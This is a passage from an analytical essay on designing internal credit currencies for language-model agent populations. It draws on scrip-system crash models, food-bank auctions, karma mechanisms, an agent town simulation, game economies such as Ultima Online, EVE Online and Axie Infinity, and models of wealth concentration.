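| 2 | 20% | 20% |
| 3 | 5% | 46% |
| 4 | 0% | 100% |

Requesters are chosen at random, so the share of requests that fail because the requester can't pay equals the share of agents with no credits. Raising the supply from 1 to 3 credits per agent cuts these failures from 46% to 5%. Almost half the agents then refuse to work, but this does little harm in a large system, because 1,000 willing agents can cover 99.99% of requests even if each can do only 1% of jobs. At 4 credits per agent, trade stops because no agent will work, even though all of them can pay.

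In practice the collapse comes earlier, because thresholds fall as the supply grows. When more agents have enough credits and stop volunteering, the system picks the remaining volunteers more often. Because earning is then easier, agents need a smaller reserve and lower their thresholds, so still more of them stop volunteering. Past a critical supply, no threshold above zero is stable. Kash and colleagues call this a monetary crash. In one of their calculated examples, with 10,000 agents, the crash came between 10.25 and 10.5 credits per agent.

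Up to that point, adding credits only improves the result, so the best supply is just below the worst one. A small error in estimating how agents behave can lead an operator to exceed the critical point, so Kash and colleagues suggest keeping the supply somewhat below it.

Even a well-chosen supply doesn't guarantee trade. If an agent expects that nobody will accept credits tomorrow, it has no reason to earn any today, so an economy in which nobody works is an equilibrium at any supply.

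In a large population, the critical supply per agent doesn't depend on the number of agents. Raising the price from 1 credit to 2 has the same effect as halving every balance, so an operator can correct a supply problem by changing one price instead of thousands of accounts.

The crash also depends on the price being fixed. If agents could raise their prices, Kash and colleagues expect that extra credits would cause inflation instead. But floating prices can lead to speculation and booms, and agents have to spend effort on bargaining. Kash and colleagues see a possible compromise in a fixed price that the operator revises occasionally, treating a crash as a sign that the price needs to rise.

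Hens, Schenk-Hoppé and Vogt (2003), in *On the Micro-foundations of Money*, tested a similar model on 36 students in Zurich, who traded in groups of six. In each round, a student could sell one unit for a coupon or buy one with a coupon. Buying earned either 10 or 5 points at random, and students knew which before they chose. After several hours of practice, they wrote down complete strategies for the game.

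All 36 bought whenever the value was high and, when it was low, sold until they had a threshold number of coupons. The median threshold was about 4, as the theory predicted, but individual thresholds ranged from 1 to 17. Hens and colleagues then ran the written strategies through 10,000 simulated rounds with different numbers of coupons. Six students can make at most three trades per round. The table gives the average number of trades for three of the groups.

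| Coupons per student | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 2 | 1.97 | 2.15 | 1.96 | 1.25 | 0 | 0 |
| Group 4 | 1.85 | 2.14 | 1.83 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Group 6 | 1.92 | 2.06 | 2.08 | 2.07 | 2.07 | 1.95 |

In the simulations, trade stopped completely in four of the six groups at 5 coupons per student. In each of the other two, someone willing to hold 12 or more coupons kept selling after the others had stopped. By 8 coupons per student, trade had stopped in every group. The students' live markets kept going.

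A shortage did less damage in this version of the game. With one coupon each, groups traded 2% to 14% less than at their best. In a second version, only a fifth of the values were high, so students usually preferred to save their coupons for a better round. With one coupon each, groups then traded 23% to 62% less. A shortage seems to be most harmful when most agents are waiting for something better to buy, which was the co-op's situation in its first crisis.

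### Hoarders and altruists

Some participants don't fit this model because they want credits for their own sake. Kash and colleagues represent these hoarders as agents that volunteer no matter how many credits they already have. Credits pile up in the hoarders' accounts, so other agents run out more often. The operator can compensate by adding credits.

Hoarders also make a crash less likely because somebody is always willing to work for another credit, as in the two student groups that kept trading. In the model, they prevent a crash and the ideal supply becomes infinite. Kash and colleagues don't take that result literally, since few people would keep hoarding something so easy to get. They also mention a problem outside the model. Some contributors to SETI@home, a project that used volunteers' computers, sent in fake results to climb its rankings.

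Altruists, who do every job they can even for a requester with no credits, have the opposite effect. On the file-sharing network Gnutella, 1% of the computers provided nearly half of the responses. Free work benefits everyone else at first, but it also makes credits less necessary, so agents lower their thresholds as if the operator had added credits. If there are enough altruists, the other agents have no reason to work.

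Kash and colleagues calculated an example in which each agent makes one request a day and can do 1% of jobs, and a worker loses a tenth as much utility from doing a job as the requester gains. In this example, about 1,145 altruists are enough to make never working the best choice for everyone else, and a large network could easily have that many. The operator can delay the crash by removing credits as free work increases.

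An operator of language-model agents should probably expect some altruists, because training these models to be helpful may lead them to do unpaid work whenever another agent asks. Altruism is harder to detect than hoarding, because the ledger shows a hoarder's growing balance but doesn't record free work. An operator that sees few payments might conclude that credits are scarce and issue more, when the right response is to remove some.

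### Returning spent credits to the population

Feeding America is a charity that distributes donated food to about 210 regional food banks. It collects the credits they spend and hands them out again every night, so it doesn't rely on the food banks to pay each other.

Until 2005, Feeding America used a queue to allocate food to food banks. The food bank at the top had four to six hours to accept or refuse a truckload, and refusing affected its position as much as accepting. Idaho's food bank was offered potatoes when it already had a warehouse full of them. Prendergast helped design the system that replaced the queue and describes it in *How Food Banks Use Markets to Feed the Poor* (2017). Food banks use a currency called shares to bid in sealed first-price auctions twice a day.

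At midnight, Feeding America's system divides the shares spent that day among all the food banks in proportion to need, which depends mainly on the number of poor people in each area. If food banks spend 10,000 shares in a day, one with 2% of the total need gets 200, whether or not it bought anything. The total supply therefore stays constant from one day to the next. Over longer periods, Feeding America adjusts the supply to match the amount of food, so 5% more food brings 5% more shares. This is meant to keep prices steady enough that food banks can use past auctions to guide their bids.

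A food bank can auction its own surplus and keep the shares from the sale. It can also bid below zero for an unwanted load and receive up to 2,000 shares for taking it away. About 5% of loads went for negative prices in 2010 and 2011.

Some food banks never spend their shares, but this does little harm. In the babysitting co-op, couples who saved deprived others of work. Feeding America's food arrives whether or not anyone spends, and prices can fall, so when some food banks save, food gets cheaper for the rest. Feeding America also stops giving shares to any food bank that has accumulated 200,000.

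The auctions showed food banks' preferences, which the queue had hidden. Between 2005 and 2011, a pound of cereal cost as much as 49 pounds of fresh produce. Food banks that concentrated on cheaper foods got 66% more of them than under the old system, and 10% more of the expensive foods, because better-supplied food banks left shares unspent.

The total supply of food rose by over 50 million pounds in the first year. Prendergast's *The Allocation of Food to Food Banks* puts the rise around the time of the change at roughly 100 million. Food banks' sales of their own surplus explain only about 12 million pounds a year, and it is hard to know how much of the rest the auctions caused. The better matching of food to food banks is a more convincing result. The system was still in use after twenty years, according to Marketplace's *How a market system helps Feeding America distribute food* (2025).

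Prendergast attributes this success partly to two unusual conditions. Over a million pounds of food arrive every day, so a food bank that finds nothing it wants can wait for something better. Food banks also stay in the system for years, so they have a reason to save. An operator that deletes each agent after one task removes that reason to save. The operator could partly restore it by passing each agent's balance to a successor, if the agents' instructions or training make them care what the successor can buy.

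In a karma mechanism, credits go directly to whoever gives way. *A self-contained karma economy for the dynamic allocation of common resources* (Elokda, Bolognani and colleagues, 2022) studies randomly paired agents that both want something only one of them can have, such as the right to cross a junction first. Both agents bid units of karma. Suppose the winner pays its bid to the loser. If an agent in a hurry bids 6 and the other bids 2, the first crosses and the second gains 6 units to use when it is in a hurry itself. An agent that always bid as if it were in a hurry would soon run out of karma.

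Elokda and colleagues proved that their model has a Nash equilibrium in which the spread of balances stays the same. The proof doesn't show that the outcome is good, so they calculated examples. When the agents were alike and gave weight to the future, the agents with the most urgent needs usually won, and access evened out over time. Differences between agents caused some problems, which redistributing karma could partly correct. In *Today Me, Tomorrow Thee* (2019), Censi, Bolognani and colleagues found that selfish agents in an earlier model came very close to the total welfare that a central planner could achieve with cooperative ones.

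Agents that ignore the future would undermine this, because they have no reason to save karma and so their bids no longer depend on how urgent their needs are. *Dynamic Resource Allocation with Karma* (2024) tested the idea on human subjects in random pairs, and suggests computing clusters as one of the next settings to test. It also raises the question of whether an operator that rations several resources should use one karma balance for all of them or a separate balance for each.

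A currency can also drift away from the right supply when members join and leave. If agents spend everything and then quit, those who remain have more credits each. If agents quit with full accounts, the others have less to trade with. Vishnumurthy, Chandrakumar and Sirer, in *KARMA*, designed a file-sharing network that corrects for this every few months. It multiplies each balance by

*ρ* = (*K*old × *N*new) / (*K*new × *N*old)

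where *K* is the total karma and *N* is the number of active members, at the start (old) and end (new) of the period. Suppose that 100 members share 1,000 units, and 20 of them spend everything and leave. The other 80 now have 12.5 units each on average. The correction factor is 0.8, which brings the average back to 10 and leaves everyone's relative position unchanged.

KARMA has no central ledger, so to calculate the factor, every member has to send a message to every other member. An operator with a complete ledger could calculate it in one step. Vishnumurthy and colleagues give no test of the correction, which might change agents' behaviour in ways the formula doesn't account for. Agents have a reason to spend now if they expect a 20% cut next week, and to wait if they expect an increase.

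KARMA also gives each newcomer a starting balance, so anyone who can rejoin under new names can collect it repeatedly. The network slows this down by making newcomers solve a computational puzzle. Kash and colleagues would instead let newcomers start with nothing and lower the price as the population grows. That removes the reason to rejoin, but it works only for agents that can earn credits before spending any, which excludes those that must buy computing time with credits before they can work.

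Adjusting the supply of credits to the number of accounts is also risky because some new accounts may be Sybil identities, meaning extra accounts that one agent controls. If so, the operator adds credits for agents that don't exist, and the real agents have more credits each, which can cause a crash. Feeding America's rule avoids this because it ties the supply to the amount of food instead of the number of members. An operator could similarly tie the supply to the amount of computing time on offer.

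### A town where agents kept their money

These designs assume that participants save credits to spend later. *But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?* gives reasons to doubt this for language-model agents. Its simulation covered a tourist district in Pokhara, Nepal, with 762 places, most with priced menus. The agents could work shifts, buy food and pay each other, and some owned businesses whose prices and wages they could change. Most runs used Qwen3.8-27B, an open model of moderate size, and lasted two simulated weeks. Money entered or left only through accounts for tourists and the government, and a ledger recorded every rupee.

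To see how demand spread through the economy, the researchers compared separate sets of runs with few and many tourists.

| | Few tourists | Many tourists | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrivals per hour | 0.5 | 6 | 12 |
| Businesses with any trade | 304 | 458 | 1.50 |
| Revenue per active business, rupees | 953 | 2,922 | 3.07 |
| Total revenue, rupees | 289,370 | 1,337,007 | 4.62 |
| Wages, rupees | 260,389 | 267,459 | 1.03 |
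| Menu items repriced | 0.27% | 0.32% | – |

Revenue rose 4.62-fold because more businesses were trading and each took in more. The small differences in wages and repricing could easily be due to chance. The share of revenue paid as wages fell from 90% to 20%, so the businesses kept nearly all of the extra money.

The town's design partly explains this. Every menu started with prices, which changed only if an owner changed them. Agents used the price-setting action about 18 times per run, out of roughly 28,000 actions. The simulation also didn't link wages to sales. A real café with three times as many customers would need more staff or longer shifts, but these businesses could apparently serve the extra tourists with about the same paid work. The result is good evidence that agents can leave an available control mostly unused, but weaker evidence that they would keep prices fixed if their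 work regularly required reviewing them.

In the second experiment, 20 randomly chosen agents out of 100 each received 5,000 rupees one day into the run. After another 311 simulated hours, about 13 days, they still had 96.7% of the money. The paper's figures for the gap in wealth just before and after the grant don't fit a payment of 5,000 rupees, but spending records also suggest that the agents kept nearly all of it. Agents with the grant spent an average of 2,096 rupees afterward, compared with 1,896 for the others. The difference is 4% of the grant and could be chance. People typically spend 20% to 50% of a windfall.

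The agents weren't short of money, although this resembles the co-op's first crisis. At the end of an ordinary run, the median agent had about 24,000 rupees, enough to last around five months at the spending rate of agents without the grant. The grant's extra 5,000 rupees let agents do almost nothing they couldn't already do, and two weeks gave them little time to find new uses for it.

In the model of Kash and colleagues, agents with such large reserves would stop working. These agents kept working and earned about 2,600 rupees each over the two weeks, so they behaved more like hoarders. Issuing coupons revived the co-op because couples were saving for fear of running out, but agents that save without that fear will hold the new credits too. In Zhang and Shang's worlds, where running out was a real danger, credits moved between agents.

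The choice of model affects how such an economy behaves. Replacing Qwen with gpt-oss-20b changed every outcome in the comparison. Median wealth fell by 23%. Failed economic actions more than doubled, so some of the changes may reflect mistakes in using the tools rather than different decisions about money. Removing the agents' memory had no detectable effect on the economic outcomes, though that test used only six matched runs per condition.

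The researchers didn't repeat the grant with gpt-oss-20b, and another model might spend far more. Their comparison of the two models also doesn't cover how wages and prices respond to demand. They didn't try reminding owners that they can raise wages when a shift sells out, which may be the simplest fix. Before deciding how many credits to issue, an operator could repeat the grant experiment by giving extra credits to a few of its own agents, chosen at random, and seeing whether they buy anything.

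## How paying out new credits causes inflation and how sinks limit it

The supply of credits changes each day by the difference between what faucets create and what sinks remove:

credits tomorrow = credits today + faucets − sinks

Suppose an operator pays each of 1,000 agents 10 new credits a day, a faucet that creates 10,000 credits daily. If it also charges each agent a flat 8 credits a day, this sink removes 8,000, and the supply grows by 2,000 a day indefinitely. The operator could instead charge each agent 4% of its balance every day. That removes almost nothing at first, but the charge grows with the balances. Once the agents hold 250,000 credits in total, the charge removes 10,000 a day, as much as the operator pays out, and the supply stops growing.

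| Days after starting from zero | Supply with a flat charge of 8 | Supply with a 4% charge |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 60,000 | 177,000 |
| 100 | 200,000 | 246,000 |
| 365 | 730,000 | 250,000 |
| 1,000 | 2,000,000 | 250,000 |

The flat charge keeps the supply lower than the 4% charge does for the first four months, so a short trial could make it look safer. Raising it to 10 credits would stop the growth, but if a faulty rule then paid out an extra 100,000 credits, they would stay in circulation. The 4% charge would remove half of them in 17 days.

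With a 4% daily charge on balances, the credit supply settles at a level that depends on how many agents are earning. If the number of agents doubles from 1,000 to 2,000, the faucet creates 20,000 credits a day instead of 10,000, and the supply settles at 500,000 instead of 250,000. The average balance is 250 credits in both cases, so whether the larger supply raises prices depends on what there is to buy.

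### From credits to prices

Economists connect money to prices with the equation

*M* × *V* = *P* × *Q*

where *M* is the number of credits, *V* is how many times the average credit changes hands in a period, *P* is the average price and *Q* is the quantity sold. Suppose agents hold 250,000 credits and spend a fifth of them each day, all on computing time. They spend 50,000 credits a day, so if the operator has 5,000 hours to sell, an hour costs 10 credits.

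Suppose the number of agents doubles and the supply rises to 500,000 credits. If they all compete for the same 5,000 hours, an hour costs 20 credits. The price stays at 10 if the operator also doubles the hours, or if the hours don't change but agents spend only a tenth of their balances each day.

The equation is always true because both sides measure total spending, but it predicts inflation only if output and the speed of spending stay the same when the supply of credits changes. With language-model agents, the speed of spending may well change. The agents in the Pokhara simulation saved nearly all of an unexpected grant, and an economy of such agents could absorb a lot of new credits before prices rose. But the agents would still hold those credits, and if the operator switched to a model more willing to spend, several months of delayed inflation might arrive at once.

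For new credits to cause inflation, prices must also be free to change. In the fixed-price systems of the previous section, too many credits made agents stop working instead. Prices for particular steps can rise even without new credits, as in the bubbles that adaptive bids can cause.

Inflation causes trouble mainly when amounts are fixed in credits. A reward of 60 credits buys six hours of computing time at the old price and three at the new one. Newcomers' starting balances lose value in the same way, and bids learned from past auctions become too low. The operator can raise payouts to compensate, but that adds more new credits. Under the 4% charge, raising payouts by 25% leads to a 25% larger supply, so a temporary rise in prices can become permanent.

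### Ultima Online's closed loop

The designers of Ultima Online, a medieval fantasy game, knew that similar games had suffered from inflation and tried to prevent it. *The In-game Economics of Ultima Online* (Simpson, 1999) describes how they made every object from a fixed stock of basic resources held in a central bank. A sword might take two units of metal, which went back to the bank when the sword broke. Monsters and the treasure they carried came from the same stock.

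Players hoarded so much that resources stopped circulating. One player kept over ten thousand identical shirts in a house. The bank ran out of material for new monsters, and players complained that the world had become boring. The designers added more resources, but players hoarded those too. Taxes or faster decay might have worked, but players hated rules that took things away from them. The designers eventually had the game create new resources from nothing at a roughly constant rate, regardless of how much the drains removed. This ended the shortage, although the hoards kept filling the game's database.

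Saving shares does little harm in Feeding America's closed loop, because the food arrives anyway. But when a player stored a shirt in Ultima Online, its cloth went out of circulation. An operator that paid rewards only from the fees it collected would be closer to Ultima Online, because if agents hoarded their credits, it would have none left to pay for work. Issuing new credits regardless of how many the sinks take in avoids this problem but risks some inflation.

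Gold, the game's money, had a similar history. It entered the game when players took it from monsters or sold goods to computer-run shopkeepers, and it left when players bought from them. At first each shop had to pay for its purchases out of its own takings. But players improved at tailoring by making clothes, so they made huge numbers of shirts that nobody needed and expected the shops to buy them. The shops went broke, so the designers let shopkeepers create the gold they paid out, with a limit of perhaps 10 purchases an hour.

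Simpson judged the resulting inflation minimal, though he was comparing it with the hyperinflation that followed a currency-duplication bug. Even so, the game was now creating money to buy useless shirts. The limit on purchases reduced how much money it created this way, but players still had an incentive to make the shirts. An operator would make the same mistake by paying for every test an agent wrote, whether or not anyone needed it.

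The designers also tried to draw gold out with luxuries. Shopkeepers sold suits of armour that were ordinary except for being blue, and players who made armour for a living protested that they couldn't compete. These items made no noticeable difference to the amount of gold. A one-time auction of red hair dye raised a lot of gold, but players queued for hours, guards had to break up fights, and the event took too much staff time to be worthwhile.

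A later expansion of Ultima Online added areas where players couldn't attack each other, so they could earn with less risk of losing what they had. Koster, who had worked on the game, called the result "a radically subsidized economy" in *The evolution of UO's economy*.

### The same rules on a new server

Simpson's account relies largely on what the designers saw, because the game had little code for tracking its economy. A decade later, Edward Castronova, Dmitri Williams and colleagues had much better data for their 2009 study of another fantasy game, EverQuest II. USC Annenberg's *How would a massive multiplayer game respond to an economic collapse?* reports that Sony gave them records of 314 million transactions. They used these to calculate the game's GDP and inflation, which nobody had done for a virtual world before.

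In-game prices rose by more than 50% in five months as new players opened accounts and started spending, according to International Business Times' *Virtual economies in videogames used as case studies*. New players alone can't explain this, since they also hunt and make things to sell, so spending must have grown faster than the supply of goods.

During the study, Sony opened a new server, a separate copy of the game world with the same rules and its own players. Its output, spending and money supply soon became almost identical to those of the older servers. Castronova and colleagues concluded that the rules written into the software largely determine these totals. This gives some support to testing a payout rule on a separate copy of a system before using it. But this was only one new server, and it attracted the same kind of people as the others. The comparison of models in Pokhara suggests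 that a test with one language model may be a poor guide to how the same rules would work with another.

### EVE Online's published accounts

The space game EVE Online publishes monthly figures on its currency, ISK. Nosy Gamer (2025), a blogger who analyses them, put the supply at 2,614.5 trillion ISK at the end of November 2025. Players spent 1,115.6 trillion that month. In January 2026, faucets, which pay out new ISK, created 203.6 trillion (Nosy Gamer, *A Different Look At EVE Online's Monthly Economic Report For January 2026*, 2026). At that rate, a year of payouts would equal more than nine-tenths of the supply. Yet the supply in November was only 7.5% larger than a year earlier.

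Sinks inside the game removed most, but not all, of the difference. The official supply counts only active accounts, so it shrinks when players leave. Nosy Gamer's *EVE Online's December 2025 Monthly Economic Report* (2026) calculates that the movement of players in and out of the game removed 12.3% of the starting supply during 2025. The two yearly figures cover slightly different months, but they imply that faucets exceeded the game's own sinks by about 20% of the supply and that departures offset more than half of that excess.

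Departures are an unreliable sink because players can come back with their money. In November 2025, during a popular expansion, reactivated accounts brought in a net 112.2 trillion ISK, more than four-fifths of that month's growth in the money supply. The latest figures, from *Friday Bullet Points on Saturday About EVE Online* (wilhelm2451, 2026), show a net gain of 1.1 trillion ISK in October 2026 after a loss of 144.7 trillion in September. An operator who deletes an agent along with its balance removes those credits for good, but a paused agent's balance can return to circulation at any time, so the ledger should count paused balances separately.

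EVE Online's prices show that tracking faucets alone can be misleading. Over the year to January 2026, ship prices fell by about 20% and mineral prices by about 50%, even though the money supply was growing. Players were mining more after the expansion changed the mining rules, so there were more goods for the money to buy. EVE Online's *Monthly Economic Report* (2026) shows total faucets up 17% in March and every price index down. In April, faucets fell and mineral prices rose by 9%. The April report also shows heavier losses in battle and less mining, which probably explain the price rise better than the change in faucets does.

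Losing a ship in battle is a sink for goods, and it pushes prices up, whereas a sink for money pushes them down. The pilot needs a replacement, so demand for ships and minerals rises while the ISK stays in players' accounts. An operator that deletes stored results or retires tools likewise makes goods scarcer without reducing the number of credits.

The speed of spending was also difficult to measure. The official reports showed it falling in early 2026, but Nosy Gamer's *EVE Online's Monthly Economic Report For February 2026* (2026) suggests that some of the fall came from the method of measurement. When players leave, their spending stops immediately, but their ISK reportedly stays in the official supply for 90 days, so the measured speed falls even if the remaining players spend as before. Total spending fell by 7.6% in February, but the month was three days shorter than January, and spending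 per day rose by 2.3%.

One of EVE Online's official charts showed the money supply shrinking by 4% in November 2025, when it had grown by 5.5%. Nosy Gamer found that the chart had used the total from 30 August for three months in a row. A month earlier, the game's developer had acknowledged that its charts of the money supply and of faucets and sinks disagreed because they used different data. An operator that trusted the wrong chart might have raised payouts while the supply was already growing quickly. Checking that yesterday's total plus faucets minus sinks equals today's total would have caught the error.

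### Axie Infinity's reward token

Players of Axie Infinity collect and battle creatures called Axies. They earned a token called SLP by winning battles and spent it to breed more Axies, and the game destroyed the tokens they spent. They could also sell SLP for real money, so its market price shows what happened when players earned tokens faster than breeding destroyed them.

A new player needed a team of three Axies, so while the game was growing quickly in 2021, breeders had plenty of customers and destroyed a lot of SLP. This sink depended on a constant stream of newcomers, but each new team also earned SLP, which increased the amount being paid out. When growth slowed, people had less reason to breed, while existing teams kept earning. The price of SLP fell from almost 40 cents in mid-2021 to around 1 cent early the next year.

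Sky Mavis, the company behind the game, cut payouts twice. In August 2021 it halved the daily rewards for playing alone, and in February 2022 it ended them, warning that the game's economy could otherwise collapse completely. The token's price recovered for a few weeks and then fell below its earlier level. Cutting new payouts did not remove the large stock of tokens that players already held, and smaller rewards gave newcomers less reason to join.

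Much of the fall in price came from people selling out of a speculative market, which a closed system of credits doesn't have. But the sink would have the same weakness in a closed system. If an operator's main sink is a fee for creating new agents, and every new agent earns from the faucet, the supply will look under control only while the population is growing.

### Choosing sinks for AI agents

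Different sinks fall on different agents, and each has its own way out.

| Sink | Who pays most | How agents avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| Fee for a service, such as computing time | Heavy users | Use less, or buy from another agent |
| Repair or upkeep | Owners of tools, storage and other assets | Rent instead of owning, or let assets lapse |
| Transaction tax | Frequent traders | Do more steps alone, or swap favours |
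| Decay of balances | Savers | Spend early, or store value in something else |
| Status goods | Whoever wants them | Don't buy |

Fees for computing time are the most natural sink, since agents can't work without computing time and the operator has to buy it anyway. But agents pay these fees only when they work, so an idle agent with a huge balance pays nothing.

Repair charges take credits out of circulation only if agents pay them to the operator. When a player in Ultima Online broke a sword and bought a new one from another player, the gold stayed in circulation. Software doesn't wear out, so the closest equivalent to repair is upkeep, such as a charge for storing an agent's memory or checking that its tools still work. Upkeep gives agents a reason to get rid of things they don't use, which might have discouraged the hoarding of the ten thousand shirts.

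Basing the charge on the wrong thing can make the problem worse. Players in Ultima Online could sell goods through automated vendors, which at first charged a fee based on the raw materials in their stock. Thieves couldn't rob a vendor, so players priced their goods too high for anyone to buy and used the vendors as cheap safes. The designers then based the fee on the asking price, so players could avoid a high fee only by setting a price low enough that someone might buy the goods. An operator could apply the same rule to reserved computing time. Each agent would name a price for its reservation, pay a fee in proportion to that price, and have to sell to any agent that offered that price.

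A transaction tax can limit the supply in the same way as a percentage charge on balances, but only while agents keep spending. In the earlier example, agents spend a fifth of their credits each day, so a 20% tax on purchases would remove the same 4% of the supply a day. If agents began hoarding and spent half as fast, the tax would remove only 2% a day, and the supply would settle at 500,000 credits instead of 250,000.

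The tax also interferes with credit assignment. In a chain of 20 agents, the reward passes back through 19 payments. With a 5% tax on each, only about 3.8 credits of a 10-credit reward would reach the first agent, even if the others kept nothing. Agents would earn more by carrying out several steps alone, including steps that a specialist would do better. The tax is probably the worst of the five sinks for a system that uses payments to reward early steps.

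Decay is the only sink that removes credits from idle balances, and it stops the supply from growing without limit even when trade slows down. However, it also penalizes agents that have a good reason to save. An agent that puts aside 100 credits for an urgent job has 29 left after 30 days of a 4% daily charge. Some agents will respond by spending faster, which pushes prices up for a while even as the number of credits falls. Others may buy something that doesn't decay, such as reserved computing time, and hoard that instead.

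The operator can protect modest savings by charging only the part of a balance above some limit. Alter Aeon, a text-based online game, takes 2% of what players hold above 1 million coins and also adjusts payouts and shop prices based on the total amount of money in the game. Its money supply reportedly varied by no more than about 10% over two years. But an agent with several accounts could keep each one under the limit, so the operator needs to know which accounts belong to the same agent.

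Sinks can also be too strong, like the computation tax that ruined one of Baum and Durdanovic's economies. An operator might start a new system with a low charge and raise it as balances grow.

Status goods appeal to game companies because players buy them voluntarily and they cost almost nothing to make. After players of Kingdom of Loathing gained huge sums by exploiting bugs, the designers responded with expensive collectibles that had no use in the game. Players buy such things to show off or to complete a collection. An AI agent usually has a task to finish, and a rare badge doesn't help with it. The operator could instruct its agents to want badges, but it would be just as easy to instruct them to return their spare credits.

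Agents can use more computing time or a better model, but those cost the operator real money. At 10 credits an hour, a surplus of 1 million credits can buy 100,000 hours of computing time. A game can absorb a surplus of that size by selling cosmetic items such as hair dye, but the operator of an agent population has to provide the hours, raise the price or cancel some of the credits.

Priority is probably the closest thing to a luxury that agents would pay for. Moving an agent to the front of a queue costs the operator almost nothing and gets the agent its result sooner. But agents will pay for priority only when there is a queue, so an operator with spare machines would still need another sink.

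## How credits concentrate in few hands and what reduces it

A credit supply can stay constant while most of it collects in a few accounts. The Gini coefficient measures this concentration, from 0 if every agent has the same balance to close to 1 if one agent has everything. It is the average gap between the balances of two agents picked at random, allowing the same agent twice, divided by twice the average balance. For four agents with 0, 1, 3 and 4 credits, the average gap is 1.75 and the average balance is 2, so the Gini coefficient is 0.44.

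### Luck among equal agents

Inequality can arise even among equally skilled agents. *Statistical mechanics of money* (Drăgulescu and Yakovenko, 2000) simulates a population that starts with equal balances. In each round, a coin toss decides which of two randomly chosen agents pays the other a fixed amount. If the loser doesn't have enough money, it pays nothing. Here are five rounds with four agents and payments of 1 credit.

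| Round | Result | A | B | C | D | Gini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 1 | A beats B | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0.19 |
| 2 | C beats B | 3 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 0.31 |
| 3 | A beats D | 4 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 0.44 |
| 4 | C beats B, who can't pay | 4 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 0.44 |
| 5 | B beats A | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 0.25 |

In a large population, balances first spread out evenly on both sides of the average. Then agents start to pile up near zero, because nobody can go lower, while a few lucky ones keep climbing. The distribution settles into an exponential shape, in which the share of agents with more than *m* credits is

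share above *m* = *e*^(−*m*/*T*)

where *T* is the average balance. If the average is 100 credits, half the agents have less than 69, and the richest tenth hold a third of all the credits. The Gini is 0.5. This shape emerges because there are vastly more ways to divide a fixed total like this than to divide it almost equally.

Drăgulescu and Yakovenko got the same result when payments varied randomly, and again when they added firms that borrowed, hired workers and sold goods. *Colloquium* (2009), a review of such models, notes that Eleonora Bennati had published similar ideas in 1988 and 1993. But the result depends on the payment rule. When each loser paid a third of its balance, few agents ended up near zero.

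Small payments take a long time to produce this much inequality. If agents start with 100 credits each and trade 1 credit at a time, the typical agent is about 10 credits from the average after 100 trades, and the Gini is about 0.06. A single trade of 10 credits has about the same effect.

Debt widens the spread of money among agents. Drăgulescu and Yakovenko also let agents who held an average of 1,000 units owe up to 800, which works out to a Gini coefficient of 0.9.

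Even after the distribution settles, individual balances keep changing, so today's rich agents will eventually be poor. A system where the same agents stay rich forever could also have a Gini of 0.5, so the operator has to track each agent's balance over time to tell the two apart.

### Bets that shrink as an agent gets poorer

In the yard-sale model, two agents bet a fraction of the poorer one's wealth. *The Nonuniversality of Wealth Distribution Tails Near Wealth Condensation Criticality* (2020) traces the model to Chakraborti in 2002. Suppose two agents start with 100 credits each, repeatedly bet 20% of the poorer one's balance on a fair coin, and take turns winning.

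| Bets so far | Latest result | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | A wins 20 | 120 | 80 |
| 2 | B wins 16 | 104 | 96 |
| 3 | A wins 19.2 | 123.2 | 76.8 |
| 4 | B wins 15.4 | 107.8 | 92.2 |
| 100 | B wins 2.2 | 187 | 13 |

B loses almost all its credits even though it wins half the bets. Each time it loses 20% and then gains 20% of what remains, it ends up with 96% of what it had, and this happens 50 times. Each bet is fair, because neither agent gains from it on average. Across many such pairs, the Bs would still average 100 credits, but about half would have nearly 200 and the rest nearly nothing.

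With more agents, the process continues until one of them owns nearly everything. *The Growth of Oligarchy in a Yard-Sale Model of Asset Exchange* (2016) describes this end state as absolute oligarchy. A poor agent recovers much more easily under fixed payments, because a win earns it as many credits as it earns a rich agent.

An internal currency could resemble either model. If every job has a set price, luck should produce something like the exponential distribution. If agents can only take jobs in proportion to what they can afford to lose, the system is closer to the yard-sale model. An operator that requires deposits for large jobs may therefore limit poor agents to small ones.

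### What made players rich in Pardus

Real participants also differ in skill, effort and opportunity. *Behavioral and Network Origins of Wealth Inequality* (Fuchs and Thurner, 2014) uses a record of every action by every player in Pardus, an online game in which players fly spaceships, build factories and trade. Many players belong to alliances, which are groups with a shared fund.

| | Gini | Poorest half's share | Richest tenth's share | Richest 1%'s share |
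|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random exchange | 0.50 | 15% | 33% | 6% |
| Pardus, all active players | 0.65 | 8% | 50% | 12% |
| Pardus, within an average alliance | 0.50 | 17% | 35% | 5% |
| Pardus, players outside alliances | 0.70 | 3% | 62% | 20% |

The Pardus figures include equipment as well as money, so they aren't directly comparable with the random-exchange model. The figure for alliances also looks more equal partly because Fuchs and Thurner credited each member with an equal share of the group's fund.

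The most active players were generally the richest (correlation 0.54). After adjusting for activity, the number of players trading with someone's factories had the strongest link to wealth, with a correlation of 0.30. Skill at gathering resources had a correlation of 0.12, and combat skill had a slightly negative one. Rich players tended to deal with people who rarely dealt with each other, so they could act as brokers. However, having many customers is partly what it means to run a successful business, so this doesn't prove that a good position came before wealth.

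Experiments give some support to the idea that connections affect inequality. *The emergence of inequality in social groups* (Tsvetkova, Wagner and Mao, 2018) analysed 33 experiments in which people played cooperation games. Earnings were more unequal when people's partners were also connected to each other, and when partners stayed the same. An operator could probably reduce inequality by rotating which agents work together, but that would also break up partnerships that work well.

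Joining Pardus early seemed to help too. Players who joined on the first day gained about 41,000 credits a day, compared with 27,000 for the last of six groups to join. The first players may have taken the best locations, or perhaps only the good players were still playing. Fuchs and Thurner checked the second explanation by including players who had quit, and called the effect marginal. But including them cut the first group's lead over the last from 52% to 34%, and the other five groups no longer differed much. The evidence is therefore stronger for an advantage to joining on the first day than for a general advantage to joining earlier.

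Each group's average wealth grew in a roughly straight line. If wealth had been generating more wealth, growth would have sped up. Pardus has no banks, limits how many factories each player can own and doesn't let players sell them, so rich players had few ways to turn their money into more income. This may be why the game had no extremely rich class.

### Returns on holdings and the case of Bittensor

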